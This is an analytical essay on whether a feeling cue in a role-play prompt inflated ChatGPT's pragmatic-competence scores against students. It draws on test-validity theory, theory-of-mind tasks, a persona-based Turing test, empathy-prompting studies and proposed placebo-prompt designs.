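The clearest difference between the treatment of ChatGPT and that of the students is in how the researchers developed the template. The assistants adjusted it until it worked consistently with ChatGPT, and the length limit, the word "sentences" and the separate line for the cue were all included to suit ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues describe no similar trials with students. A template fitted to students might, for instance, have asked them to write only one speaker's lines or allowed them more turns.

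The researchers had to make some adjustments, because they have no dialogue to compare when a model responds with a story. The template combined instructions that worked with ChatGPT and situations from research on people that had worked with them, so it was not entirely new to human participants.

If the researchers try several prompts and keep the one that produces the best conversations, the final score may partly reflect their persistence. They would be comparing ChatGPT at its best with students who had one version of the task. A teacher would create the same problem by rewriting an exam question until one pupil answered it well and then giving it to the whole class.

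The trials also used scenarios from the study itself. AI developers normally adjust a system on one set of examples and test it on another, since wording that works well on the first set may work less well elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had 138 published scenarios left over after choosing their 74, and could have developed the template on some of those.

It is hard to tell how much this helped ChatGPT. Getting it to write dialogue has little to do with pragmatic competence, but the authors also found that the cue made the conversations natural, and naturalness is closer to what the students later rated.

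## Is the cue a hint that inflates the score or an instruction that makes the task clear?

If the cue helped ChatGPT more than the students, it may have given away part of the answer, which would make ChatGPT look more competent than it was. But it could also have made clear what kind of answer the researchers wanted. The students may have guessed that without help, in which case leaving out the cue would have made ChatGPT look less competent than it was.

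### What the cue does for the speaker

Someone answering the library call has to get four things right:

| Step | In the library scenario | What the cue supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the offence | Your lapse cost the caller an hour | "Apologetic" implies that you did something wrong |
| Infer both people's feelings | You should be sorry, and she is probably annoyed | Both feelings |
| Choose the speech act | Apologise before proposing another day | Nearly all of it, since apologetic people usually apologise |
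| Choose the words | "I'm so sorry, I completely forgot" | Only a general tone |

Each of these steps can go wrong separately, even though real speakers don't work through them one by one and may blurt out "oh no, I'm so sorry" before thinking about any of them. You might not realise that the missed meeting mattered, or you might realise that the caller is annoyed and decide to make a joke of it.

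A speaker needs sociopragmatic competence to notice the offence, infer the feelings involved and decide to apologise, while finding the words mostly takes pragmalinguistic competence. Because the cue states both people's feelings, a good score with the cue is better evidence that a speaker can word an apology than that they know when to make one.

The cue leaves some social judgement to the writer, who has to decide how much to apologise. They can still grovel, or spend four turns on excuses.

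On the other hand, the cue may affect some of the ratings directly. One of the six features the students rated was understanding of context, and a writer who has been told that the caller is annoyed can infer less and still appear to understand the context. The questionnaire also covered the behaviour of both speakers, so a caller who sounds suitably annoyed may make the whole conversation seem more appropriate.

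Some tests for people give separate credit for the early steps. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the Faux Pas Test, which consists of 20 short stories, half of which contain an awkward remark. In one, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and tells Helen she was going to wear it to Helen's surprise party. The reader first says whether anyone said something awkward, then answers questions about why it was awkward, what Sarah had remembered and how Helen felt. A reader who doesn't spot the awkward remark gets no points for that story, even if their other answers are sensible. Telling the reader at the start that Sarah feels embarrassed would give away much of the test.

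### Easier and narrower

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two faults that such a cue could introduce. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when extraneous clues let some people answer correctly without using the ability being tested, so their scores are too high. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure.

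The cue could make the test too easy for a model that apologises only because the prompt says "apologetic". It could also narrow what the test measures for every model, because none would have to work out that the caller deserves an apology. Similarly, if a maths teacher writes the method on the board during an exam, the pupils who didn't know it gain the most, and no pupil's mark shows whether they could have chosen the method themselves.

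Messick also counts familiar test material as a source of irrelevant easiness. His example is a sight-reading test in which some musicians already know the piece. ChatGPT may also have had this advantage, since the scenarios came from published papers.

Whether a clue is irrelevant depends on what the tester wants to measure, which Messick calls "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in explaining mathematical ideas might be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American maths teachers call mathematical power. The cue is harmless if a researcher wants to know only whether ChatGPT can word an apology, and it may even improve the test by ensuring that every writer attempts one. But Chen and colleagues' claim went beyond wording, since they also reported parity on sociopragmatic features.

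### A worked example

Suppose raters score apologies by a model and by a group of people on a five-point scale, with and without the cue. These average scores are invented:

| | Uncued | Cued | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Humans | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.1 |

A researcher could compare the model with people in three ways:

- **Neither has the cue.** The model scores 3.4 − 4.1 = −0.7, so it is clearly behind.
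- **Only the model has the cue.** The model scores 4.2 − 4.1 = +0.1, so it appears to be slightly ahead. This is the comparison that Godwin-Jones thought the study had made.
- **Both have the cue.** The difference is 4.2 − 4.2 = 0.0, which looks like parity. This is probably the comparison that Chen and colleagues made.

Inflation is the model's gain from the cue minus the human gain:

Inflation = (M1 − M0) − (H1 − H0)

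M is the model's average score, H is the human average, 1 means cued and 0 means uncued. Here, inflation is (4.2 − 3.4) − (4.2 − 4.1) = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Giving both groups the cue treats them equally but hides the 0.7-point gap between their uncued scores. The formula makes the reason easier to see when its terms are in a different order:

Inflation = (M1 − H1) − (M0 − H0)

Inflation is the cued gap minus the uncued gap. A study that gives everyone the cue measures only the cued gap, so it can't determine the inflation. Suppose both cued scores are 4.2. If the model would have scored 4.1 without the cue, inflation is zero. If it would have scored 4.4, and the cue lowered its score by making it apologise too much, inflation is −0.3.

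The formula does not explain why the model gained more. The uncued score of 3.4 is the better guide to what the model can do if the cue gave away the answer, but 4.2 is the better guide if the model misunderstood the task without the cue. An inflation of 0.7 therefore doesn't prove that the model's cued score overstates its competence.

### What is an answer worth after a hint?

Psychologists have faced a version of this question when testing people. The Hinting Task, which is often given to people with schizophrenia, has ten short stories that each end with an indirect remark. *Measuring mentalizing* (Klein, Springfield and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Patsy gets off a train with three heavy suitcases while John is standing behind her. She says to him, "Gosh! These suitcases are a nuisance." The participant has to say what she really means. The caller's remark that she waited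 for an hour is indirect in much the same way.

If the participant answers wrongly, the examiner gives another hint. A correct answer earns two points at the first attempt and one after the extra hint, so total scores range from 0 to 20. Under this rule, a speaker who first offered the caller Thursday and apologised only after reading the word "apologetic" would get half marks.

The Hinting Task's half marks for succeeding after an extra hint are a convention and don't measure how much the hint helped. A participant who succeeds at the second attempt has also had more time to think. It is more useful that everyone first tries without the extra hint, because the examiner then knows what they could do alone. Chen and colleagues don't have this information for ChatGPT.

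Inflation is also hard to measure with the Hinting Task because many healthy people get almost everything right, and a hint can't raise a perfect score. Klein and colleagues compared the original scoring rules with stricter ones on the answers of 774 people with and without psychotic disorders. Under the original rules, it was enough to say that Patsy wanted help with her suitcases. The stricter rules also required the participant to say that she wanted John to carry them, and they lowered the average score and the number of people with full marks. Lenient raters in a test of apologies could similarly leave people little room to improve, which would make inflation look larger than it is.

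### ChatGPT on the Hinting Task

Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023), in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, gave the Hinting Task to ChatGPT. Version 3.5 did rather badly. Adding cues that a character was trying to communicate something did not improve its answers, but asking specifically about the character's intentions did. GPT-4 did better but still scored below the average for healthy people.

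Holl-Etten and colleagues report that in this experiment GPT-3.5 scored about 40–45% at first and 60–80% with help, while GPT-4 scored about 67% and neurotypical adults around 80%. They attribute GPT-3.5's improvement to added cues or targeted questions, although the original abstract attributes it only to the questions. They also report that Strachan and colleagues found GPT-4 scoring close to 100% on the same task in 2024, higher than the human participants. Because the two studies' results conflict, neither is a firm basis for conclusions.

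In this test, asking a more specific question helped, but adding hints about communication did not. Yet Godwin-Jones cited the test to show that AI needs extra hints.

A question about Patsy's intentions doesn't reveal what she wants, so ChatGPT still had to work that out. It did so more often when the question directed it to her intentions, which suggests that it had some ability the standard wording hadn't brought out. An earlier version of the paper, *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023), similarly suggests that ChatGPT can answer questions about what characters intend or believe but doesn't regularly mention these things unprompted.

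The library cue gives more help than the question about intentions did, because it supplies the feelings instead of leaving the writer to work them out. The equivalent in the Hinting Task would be to tell ChatGPT that Patsy wants John to carry her suitcases and then ask it to write her next line.

Models of that period could probably have benefited from the help, because they were not always as good at identifying emotions as Chen and colleagues suggested. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Attanasio and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored 53% and GPT-4 scored 65% on a test of attributing emotions, about the same as autistic participants.

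Newer models are much better at tests of this general kind. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), they were close to perfect on the Strange Stories, which test the understanding of lies, jokes and misunderstandings. Such a model may easily identify the caller's feelings when asked, but that doesn't establish that it will consider them when it writes a conversation and nobody has mentioned feelings.

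### The case for giving the cue

People and animals often fail tests of things they know. Psychologists therefore have good reasons to be wary of the strict view that a competent speaker needs no cue, so any improvement from one is undeserved.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, bases his argument on Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expected the floating object to fall, and their poor control of their hands makes them seem ignorant.

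Chen and colleagues, by contrast, approvingly quote the remark that "performance is competence that can be observed". The babies are a reason to doubt this as a general rule. If ChatGPT had written a poor apology without the cue, the cause could have been ignorance of what the caller was owed or something less interesting, such as a misunderstanding of the kind of dialogue the researchers wanted.

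Firestone argues for "species-fair" comparisons, which sometimes require different tasks for different creatures. For example, psychologists studying how animals and people learn from rewards might give rats water and adults money. On this view, whether ChatGPT and the students received the same prompt doesn't settle whether the comparison is fair. Even if Godwin-Jones were right about what the students received, he would need a further argument to show that giving ChatGPT an extra line was unfair.

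A grammar example is closer to the library test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over sentences in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject, as in "The notes that the student whom the teachers like borrowed are missing." Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences better than language models. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had been given. The original comparison had partly measured how well the people and the models understood the task.

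The same could be true of role-play tests. The students could presumably guess that the researchers wanted a believable conversation rather than a perfectly polite one, while ChatGPT might have needed the prompt to make that clear.

Hu and Frank (2024) tested the general idea behind this argument in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary task demand makes a test harder without being part of the ability it measures. In one experiment, the models had to tell a correct sentence ("Rachelle had bought that chair") from an incorrect one ("Rachelle had bought that chairs"). In the demanding version, Hu and Frank asked the model which sentence was better, and it had to answer 1 or 2. In the other, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, which doesn't require understanding a question.

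The study tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models generally did better when the demands were lower, and the smaller models usually benefited more. This pattern was statistically significant in three of the four abilities tested. The models had not been further trained as chatbots, so the result may not carry over directly to ChatGPT, but it shows that a low score can partly reflect the format of a test.

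Hu and Frank also adjusted for scores near the top of the scale by comparing most of their results in log odds, where a rise from 80% to 90% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 69%. It would be sensible to do the same when measuring inflation from percentage scores, since people may have less room to improve than models do.

Chatbots may also need the cue because their training as polite assistants may lead them to write a caller who forgives the lapse at once. If so, "as if the classmate's friend feels annoyed" lets the chatbot write a character who is less gracious than an assistant should be. Without it, the test would partly measure the chatbot's trained politeness. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible and would also apply to their nine complaint scenarios.

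### How far the case goes

These arguments justify helping a model understand a test, but they are less convincing as a defence of telling it the feelings that a competent speaker would infer.

Lampinen's examples showed the models what sort of task they faced but didn't give the right verb for the sentence under test. The equivalent for the library scenario would be a sample conversation about a different situation. ChatGPT could learn from it how long and how realistic its dialogue should be, but would still have to work out that the caller deserved an apology.

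Hu and Frank distinguish the demands of a task from its difficulty. Putting a sum into a word problem changes the demands of an arithmetic test, while using larger numbers changes the difficulty of the arithmetic itself. They argue that a test with fewer auxiliary demands is a purer measure of the ability, though not necessarily an easier test. In a test of sociopragmatic competence, inferring the caller's feelings is part of the ability being tested, so adding the cue is more like making the numbers smaller than making the wording clearer.

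Firestone makes a related point about an experiment he uses as an example. Researchers fitted an image-recognition system with a simulated human retina, then altered pictures until the system misclassified them. The altered pictures could fool people too. Firestone stresses that nobody had programmed human behaviour into the system, and that the result would have been less interesting if someone had. Telling ChatGPT to write "as if you feel apologetic" is closer to programming in the behaviour the test measures.

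His article is also mainly about failures. He warns against concluding too quickly that a machine lacks an ability, whereas Chen and colleagues reported a success. Millière and Rathkopf point out that performance can understate competence, as when a nervous student fails a test despite knowing the material, or overstate it, as when a student passes by cheating.

In the library cue, "annoyed" may well correct for a chatbot's habit of making everyone pleasant, although it also reveals how the caller feels. "Apologetic" is harder to defend as a correction, because a polite assistant hardly needs to be told to apologise.

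### How to tell a crutch from a clarification

A cue inflates the score if it supplies a judgement that the model can't make itself, but it clarifies the task if the model can make the judgement and doesn't detect that the task requires it.

The most informative test would be to give the model an instruction that explains the task without naming the feelings. For example, the prompt could end with "Write what two real people would say. They may feel and show any emotion that suits the situation." If this raised the invented model's score from 3.4 to about 4.2, the model must have been able to work out the feelings from the scenario, and the original cue mostly clarified the task. If the score stayed near 3.4 until the prompt contained the words "apologetic" and "annoyed", the cue was a hint that inflated the score. A score of 3.8 would suggest that half of the gain came from understanding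 the task and half from being told the feelings.

The general instruction could mislead too. It mentions emotion, so a model might make every character emotional and every speaker sorry. A researcher could check for this with a version of the story in which the caller went to the library on the wrong day and calls to say so. She still waited for an hour, but the speaker owes her sympathy, not an admission of fault. If the model has the speaker accept the blame in both versions, its replies don't depend on who was at fault.

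Another approach is to simplify the task without adding information about feelings. The model could read the uncued library scenario and choose between an apology and the cheerful offer of Thursday. If it reliably chose the apology but didn't write one in its own dialogues, the writing task would understate its competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that a model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different answers.

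A multiple-choice question has the same weakness as the cue, because it shows the model the apology. Choosing a good apology over an obviously rude reply takes little social judgement. The test would be more convincing if the wrong answers included an apology much too strong for the lapse.

A researcher who has only cued prompts can still test the model's judgement by changing the severity of the offence. If the caller waited ten minutes instead of an hour, a competent writer should apologise less, even though the cue is still "apologetic". A model that produces the same lavish apology both times is probably following the cue and ignoring the situation. If the apology becomes suitably smaller, the model is using at least some of the judgement that the cue leaves to it.

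Brunet-Gouet and colleagues' question about intentions comes closest to a clarification of this kind, but it also raises a disagreement that experiments can't settle. ChatGPT 3.5 did better when the question directed it to a character's intentions, which could mean that it had the competence all along. But in ordinary conversation nobody asks you what the other person intends or feels before you respond, and someone who considers it only when asked will offend a lot of people. Remembering to consider it is arguably part of sociopragmatic competence. The cue "think about how she feels" is already advice on how to treat her, unlike "write a realistic conversation", which explains the test.

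## What happens to a model's results when the attitude or persona is added or removed?

The simplest way to find out whether the cue matters is to delete it and rerun the test. A brief search found no experiment that does this with apologies, complaints or any other speech act. For now, the effect of a line like "as if you feel apologetic" has to be estimated from studies that changed something similar in a different kind of test.

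The closest of these studies is a Turing test in which models held conversations with and without a persona prompt. The next closest is a study of sympathetic replies to people in difficulty, which varied how much empathy GPT-4 was told to show. That instruction is nearer to an attitudinal cue than a persona is, but every version of the prompt mentioned empathy in some form. The most distant studies changed the prompt in tests of understanding, where the model judges people or answers questions about them instead of talking to them. The newest models in these studies came out in 2025, and models from late 2026 are considerably stronger.

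### A Turing test with and without a persona

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports running this test with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The interrogator saw the two conversations side by side and had up to five minutes. Both the person and the machine tried to pass as human.

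Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, took the Turing test with two prompts. The plain prompt said that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the human players' instructions, some recent news, and facts that the participants would have in common, such as the payment or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt included the same kind of background but added a character, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

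Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4o with the plain prompt only. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether the interrogators could spot an obvious machine.

The table shows how often the interrogators picked the machine as the human. A rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

| Machine | Prolific participants | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | 69.2% |
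| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% | 27.7% |
| LLaMa with persona | 64.7% | 45.4% |
| LLaMa without persona | 47.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% | 16.7% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's rate by 33.4 percentage points among the Prolific participants and by 41.5 points among the students. LLaMa's rose by 17.6 and 19 points, respectively. GPT-4.5's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 20 to 47 points for the Prolific participants and about 28 to 55 for the students.

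When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, the interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the actual human. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The human players received no persona, so this comparison really was unequal in the way Godwin-Jones thought the ChatGPT study was. The results show how much the persona helped the model, but not how much it inflated the model's results, because nobody measured how the same persona would have affected people's results. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

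The students were 21 on average and may already have resembled that character, in which case playing it would have helped them little. The Prolific participants were 39 on average, and playing it might have made some of them more convincing while others sounded unnatural using younger people's vocabulary. If the persona would not have made people less convincing, the inflation could have been at most the model's gains of 33 and 42 points.

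### What a pass that depends on a prompt means

Jones and Bergen don't think that dependence on the persona undermines the models' passing result. They argue that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that a language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as stating that it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, which they think would not substantially change the conclusion.

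The first argument justifies giving the model some prompt, but the plain prompt had already dealt with the trivial failure by making the goal clear. It left out only what a convincing human sounds like. Jones and Bergen concede that the models' failure with this prompt is significant, because it suggests that even very capable models can't easily infer what behaviour will seem human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news article about the study, Bergen says that models can appear human-like but may have less of "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

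The plain prompt, much like an instruction to "write what two real people would say", explained the task without supplying the answer. GPT-4.5 still lost most of its games with this prompt, so the persona must have helped by telling it how to behave. In a role-play test, that would make the persona more of a hint than a clarification.

The argument about training is harder to assess because it depends on what the model learns. The model would deserve credit if it learned to judge from the situation how a person would sound, since the persona used to supply that. It would not if it had learned only to write like a shy 19-year-old in every situation, including a job interview, where that would work badly.

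Jones and Bergen also doubt that superficial tricks such as casual grammar were enough for the models to pass, because a machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than the real person half the time. This is reasonable, although the people in those games had no coaching.

Before the main experiments, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts on seven models and kept the ones that worked best. In the study of apologies and requests, researchers also adjusted a template to suit ChatGPT. But only Jones and Bergen then tested their chosen prompt in new games with new groups of people, so its success there cannot be a lucky result from the earlier trials.

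### How far the Turing test resembles a role-play test

A persona is much broader than an attitudinal cue. The young introvert persona includes a vocabulary, interests and a way of treating strangers, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference. The interrogators most often cited linguistic style to explain their decisions (27% of games), followed by the way the conversation flowed (23%), so slang may account for much of the persona's effect. An attitudinal cue doesn't specify a style, and a caller who "feels annoyed" can express it in long, tidy sentences.

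Seeming human is also a different goal from responding well. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Someone who answers the library call with "lol my bad" might be convincing as a human and still leave the caller feeling that she deserved a better reply.

The two prompts also differed in length. In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) count 187 words in the persona prompt and 21 in the plain one, excluding the background information that both contained. They suggest why such a small addition can change so much. A prompt doesn't change the model's trained parameters, but the model computes additional numbers while processing it, and these determine how the model transforms the text. Their quantity grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Giunti and Garavaglia calculate that a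 prompt of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) would produce about 944 million of these numbers in GPT-3, equal to roughly 0.5% of its fixed parameters.

This makes it less surprising that a short text can have a large effect, but it doesn't predict how large the effect of a particular text will be. Giunti and Garavaglia stress that two prompts of the same length can have different effects, and they offer their account only as a possible explanation of the Turing test result, which still needs testing. Adding the five words "as if you feel apologetic" could change a model's results as much as adding a whole persona, or hardly at all.

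It is also unclear whether newer models still need the persona. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59.3% of games and LLaMa in 55.6%. The persona therefore continued to work in longer conversations, but both models had it in every game, so there is no score for GPT-5 without it.

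Comparing GPT-4o's pass rates in the new study and an earlier one by the same group would exaggerate the persona's effect, because the test format also changed. GPT-4o passed as human 77% of the time with a persona in the earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, and 21% of the time without one in the new study. But in the earlier test, the interrogator talked to only one partner and had nobody to compare it with. Real people passed only 71% of the time under those conditions.

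### Telling a model how warm to be

Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, changed something closer to an attitude. They took 15 Reddit posts about problems with children, relationships or work. In one, a young woman asks how to comfort an older colleague whose long relationship has ended. A research assistant trained in psychology wrote a reply to each post, as did GPT-4 and two smaller models, Llama 2 and Mistral. About 190 people then rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale, without being told which came from an AI.

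GPT-4 also wrote two extra versions of each reply, one showing very high empathic understanding and one showing very little. For the woman with the heartbroken colleague, the low-empathy version included the line "breakups are tough, but she'll get over it".

| Writer and instruction | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, low empathy | 2.21 |
| Research assistant | 3.41 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 4.09 |
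| GPT-4, high empathy | 4.14 |

Asking GPT-4 for high empathy added only 0.05 points to the ordinary result, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.13). Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may already show a great deal of empathy without being asked.

Asking more strongly for warmth produced almost no gain in the model's results, which is evidence against large inflation for warm attitudes. Inflation can't be larger than the model's gain unless the cue makes people's answers worse. If chatbots are as ready to be apologetic as they are to be warm, the word "apologetic" in the library prompt may have added little to what ChatGPT would have written anyway.

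The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though, because the ordinary prompt already contained a cue. Lee and colleagues had told GPT-4 that it was a peer supporter and should write an "appropriate and empathic response". They therefore compared a strong cue with a moderate one, and GPT-4 might have scored lower if nobody had mentioned empathy. (They had also told the research assistant to be empathic, so GPT-4's lead over the human writer did not come from an unequal instruction on that point.)

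The posts also made the task easier. The woman writes that her colleague is very sad and adds, "I just feel horrible", so GPT-4 did not have to infer either person's feelings. The library scenario without its cue mentions only a forgotten meeting and an hour's wait.

GPT-4's rating fell by nearly two points when it had to show little empathy, so it could write coldly but didn't do so by default. Part of the fall may be exaggerated, because a single prompt asked for both extra versions and GPT-4 may have made them as different as possible. Even so, an instruction to be cold or annoyed can change a reply far more than an instruction to be kind.

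We can't tell from Lee and colleagues' posts whether such a change would raise or lower a score in a role-play test. Coldness is a fault in a reply to someone worried about a friend, but some coldness is normal in a complaint to a neighbour who has played loud music for the third night running, and a model that stayed warm throughout would sound less like a person. An "annoyed" cue could therefore improve the result considerably, or it could produce a tirade, which would be no better than too much warmth.

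The library prompt contains one attitude of each kind, since the speaker is apologetic and the caller is annoyed. Judging by GPT-4's behaviour, the cue may have improved the caller's lines more than the apology, which is what the scenario is meant to test. Students who rated the whole conversation would have credited ChatGPT for both.

### Well liked but formulaic

Chatbots' warm replies also follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divided replies to troubled Reddit users into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person wrote, validating their feelings, giving advice and describing a similar experience. They then looked for sequences of tactics that many replies shared.

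A typical AI reply may open by expressing feeling ("I'm really sorry to hear that"). It then paraphrases the problem and tells the writer that their reaction is understandable, perhaps with a word of encouragement, before alternating between practical advice and further reassurance. In the first set of replies, this template fitted 83–90% of the replies from each of three models and 40% of the replies by people with a background in psychology. Gueorguieva and colleagues had found the template in these same replies, so they checked it on a second set, from newer models and ordinary Reddit users. It fitted 60–83% of the AI replies and 6% of the human ones.

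In the first set, raters found the models' formulaic responses more empathetic than the human writers' responses. The three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 out of five for empathy, and the human writers averaged 3.71.

These findings suggest that adding or removing a cue may leave a model's ratings unchanged for two different reasons. If a researcher removes "apologetic" from the library prompt and the ratings stay the same, the model may have inferred that the caller deserved an apology, or it may begin most conversations about a problem apologetically. The version of the story in which the caller went to the library on the wrong day would help distinguish these explanations.

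The word "sorry" makes this particularly difficult. Lee and colleagues found that replies containing "sorry" or "really sorry" tended to receive higher empathy ratings. In a reply to a stranger's troubles, "sorry" expresses sympathy without admitting fault, but a researcher coding strategies in the library call would mark it as an apology. A model that habitually expresses sympathy could therefore get credit for recognising an offence.

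Gueorguieva and colleagues' results also show that a model might look fairly similar to one group of people and very different from another, whatever its prompt says about feelings. None of the models in the first set described a personal experience, but 17% of the replies by people with a psychology background did, as did 68% of those by Reddit users.

### Personalities in tests of understanding

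Role-play tests require a model to understand as well as speak, and a persona can affect its understanding too. In *PHAnToM*, Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024) asked several small or early models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, about conversations that one of the characters had partly missed. The models had to work out whether this character knew a certain fact, whether they could answer a question about it, or what they believed. Before asking the questions, the researchers told the model to imagine being someone with one of eight personalities, which ranged from agreeable and conscientious to narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian (cold and manipulative).

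The effects varied widely. On the questions about who could give an answer, the Machiavellian personality lowered Llama 2's score by 33 points on a 100-point scale, and the psychopathic one lowered it by 27.8. The agreeable personality raised GPT-3.5's score on the same questions by 4.3 points. Overall, unpleasant personalities hurt scores more than pleasant ones, but there were exceptions. The Machiavellian personality raised Mistral's score by 6.3 points on the questions about who knew what, and the psychopathic one raised GPT-3.5's score by 4.1 points on the questions about beliefs.

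These personalities contained no clues to the correct answers. A manipulative person can tell who was in the room as well as a kind one can, so a model that kept its role separate from its reasoning would have given the same answers whichever personality it was given. Any change in the score was a side effect of the extra text.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since newer models make far fewer mistakes on tests of this kind. Its warning still applies when removing a cue changes a model's score. The cue may have contained a useful hint, but adding almost any description of a person could also disturb some models' answers.

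### Prompts based on pragmatic theory

More recent models have a different weakness. They often recognise what a remark suggests about the speaker but misjudge how strongly it does so. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) used an experiment in which Jamie tells either an insurance agent or a friend who is thinking of buying a bicycle that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". The original experiment had six such scenarios, and its 371 participants rated the speaker on qualities such as competence and helpfulness. They considered the precise speakers more competent, especially when precision mattered, as it does in an insurance claim.

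Mühlenbernd gave the same task to GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The basic prompt used the same instructions people had received. A second version added an instruction to consider what the speaker might know and what motives they might have. A third added a worked example of reasoning about what else the speaker could have said, and a fourth included both additions.

The human data contained ten significant effects. All the models got the direction of all ten right, even with the basic prompt. To measure whether they also got the strength right, Mühlenbernd divided the size of each effect in the model's ratings by its size in the human ratings:

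Effect size ratio = |model's difference| ÷ |human difference|

A ratio of 1 is a perfect match. If people rate the precise speaker one point more competent than the vague one and a model makes the difference two points, the ratio is 2 and the model is exaggerating. The overall error is the average distance of the ten ratios from 1, so lower is better:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
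|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| With knowledge and motives | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| With alternative wordings | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| With both | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The line about knowledge and motives reduced the error by more than 40% for Claude and Gemini. It made no real difference to GPT on this measure, although GPT's individual ratings did move closer to the human ones. The worked example about alternative wordings helped GPT slightly but made Claude and Gemini exaggerate even more.

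The line about knowledge and motives gives the model less help than an attitudinal cue, because the model still has to judge what Jamie knows or wants. Like the question about intentions that helped ChatGPT with indirect remarks, the line seems to have helped Claude and Gemini make better use of an ability they already had.

The results for alternative wordings show that sensible advice can make a model's results worse. A model that already exaggerates what a remark suggests may exaggerate further when the prompt emphasises the wording. Similarly, the word "apologetic" could make a model apologise too much, but this is only an analogy, because Mühlenbernd's models were rating speakers and had no reason to apologise. The people in the original experiment did the task without the extra lines, so the figures measure the prompts' effect on the models but can't show inflation.

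### What a placebo prompt would isolate

Mühlenbernd's additions came from established ideas in pragmatics, but those ideas may not be the only reason for any improvement in the ratings. The extra lines also made the prompt longer and encouraged the model to consider several possibilities before answering, so any thoughtful-sounding instruction might have had some of the same effect.

A placebo prompt could test whether the improvement comes from the pragmatic theory in the prompt. It would have the same length, tone and format as the real prompt but present an invented theory. For example, it could state that listeners judge speakers by the number of syllables in their sentences, and tell the model to consider several possible reasons for the syllable count before rating. If the real line about knowledge and motives worked better than the placebo, the difference would show how much its content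 contributed. If there were no difference, the improvement could not be credited to pragmatic theory.

The same method would work for an attitudinal cue. A researcher could replace "as if you feel apologetic" with "as if you feel sleepy", which also names a feeling but doesn't suggest an apology. If a model's conversations scored 3.4 with no cue, 3.6 with "sleepy" and 4.2 with "apologetic" (invented numbers), then 0.2 of the 0.8 gain would come from mentioning any feeling, perhaps because it makes the characters livelier, and 0.6 from naming the right one.

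It is hard to find an unrelated feeling to use as a placebo, because hardly any feeling is neutral. A model told to play a sleepy speaker might apologize poorly, which would lower the placebo score and make the word "apologetic" look more helpful than it was. Averaging results across several unrelated feelings would reduce this problem. The test would still need a prompt that names no feeling, to show whether the placebo itself raised or lowered the score.

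A placebo separates the effect of the cue's content from the effect of adding words to the prompt, but it can't show whether the model needed that content or only a reminder. The general instruction to write what real people would say is better suited to that question.

### Where the cue is likely to matter

The size of a cue's effect probably depends on how far the model's usual behaviour is from what the cue describes. GPT-4.5 doesn't normally write like a teenager who spends too much time online, so the persona made a large difference. GPT-4's replies were already sympathetic, and asking for more sympathy made almost no difference.

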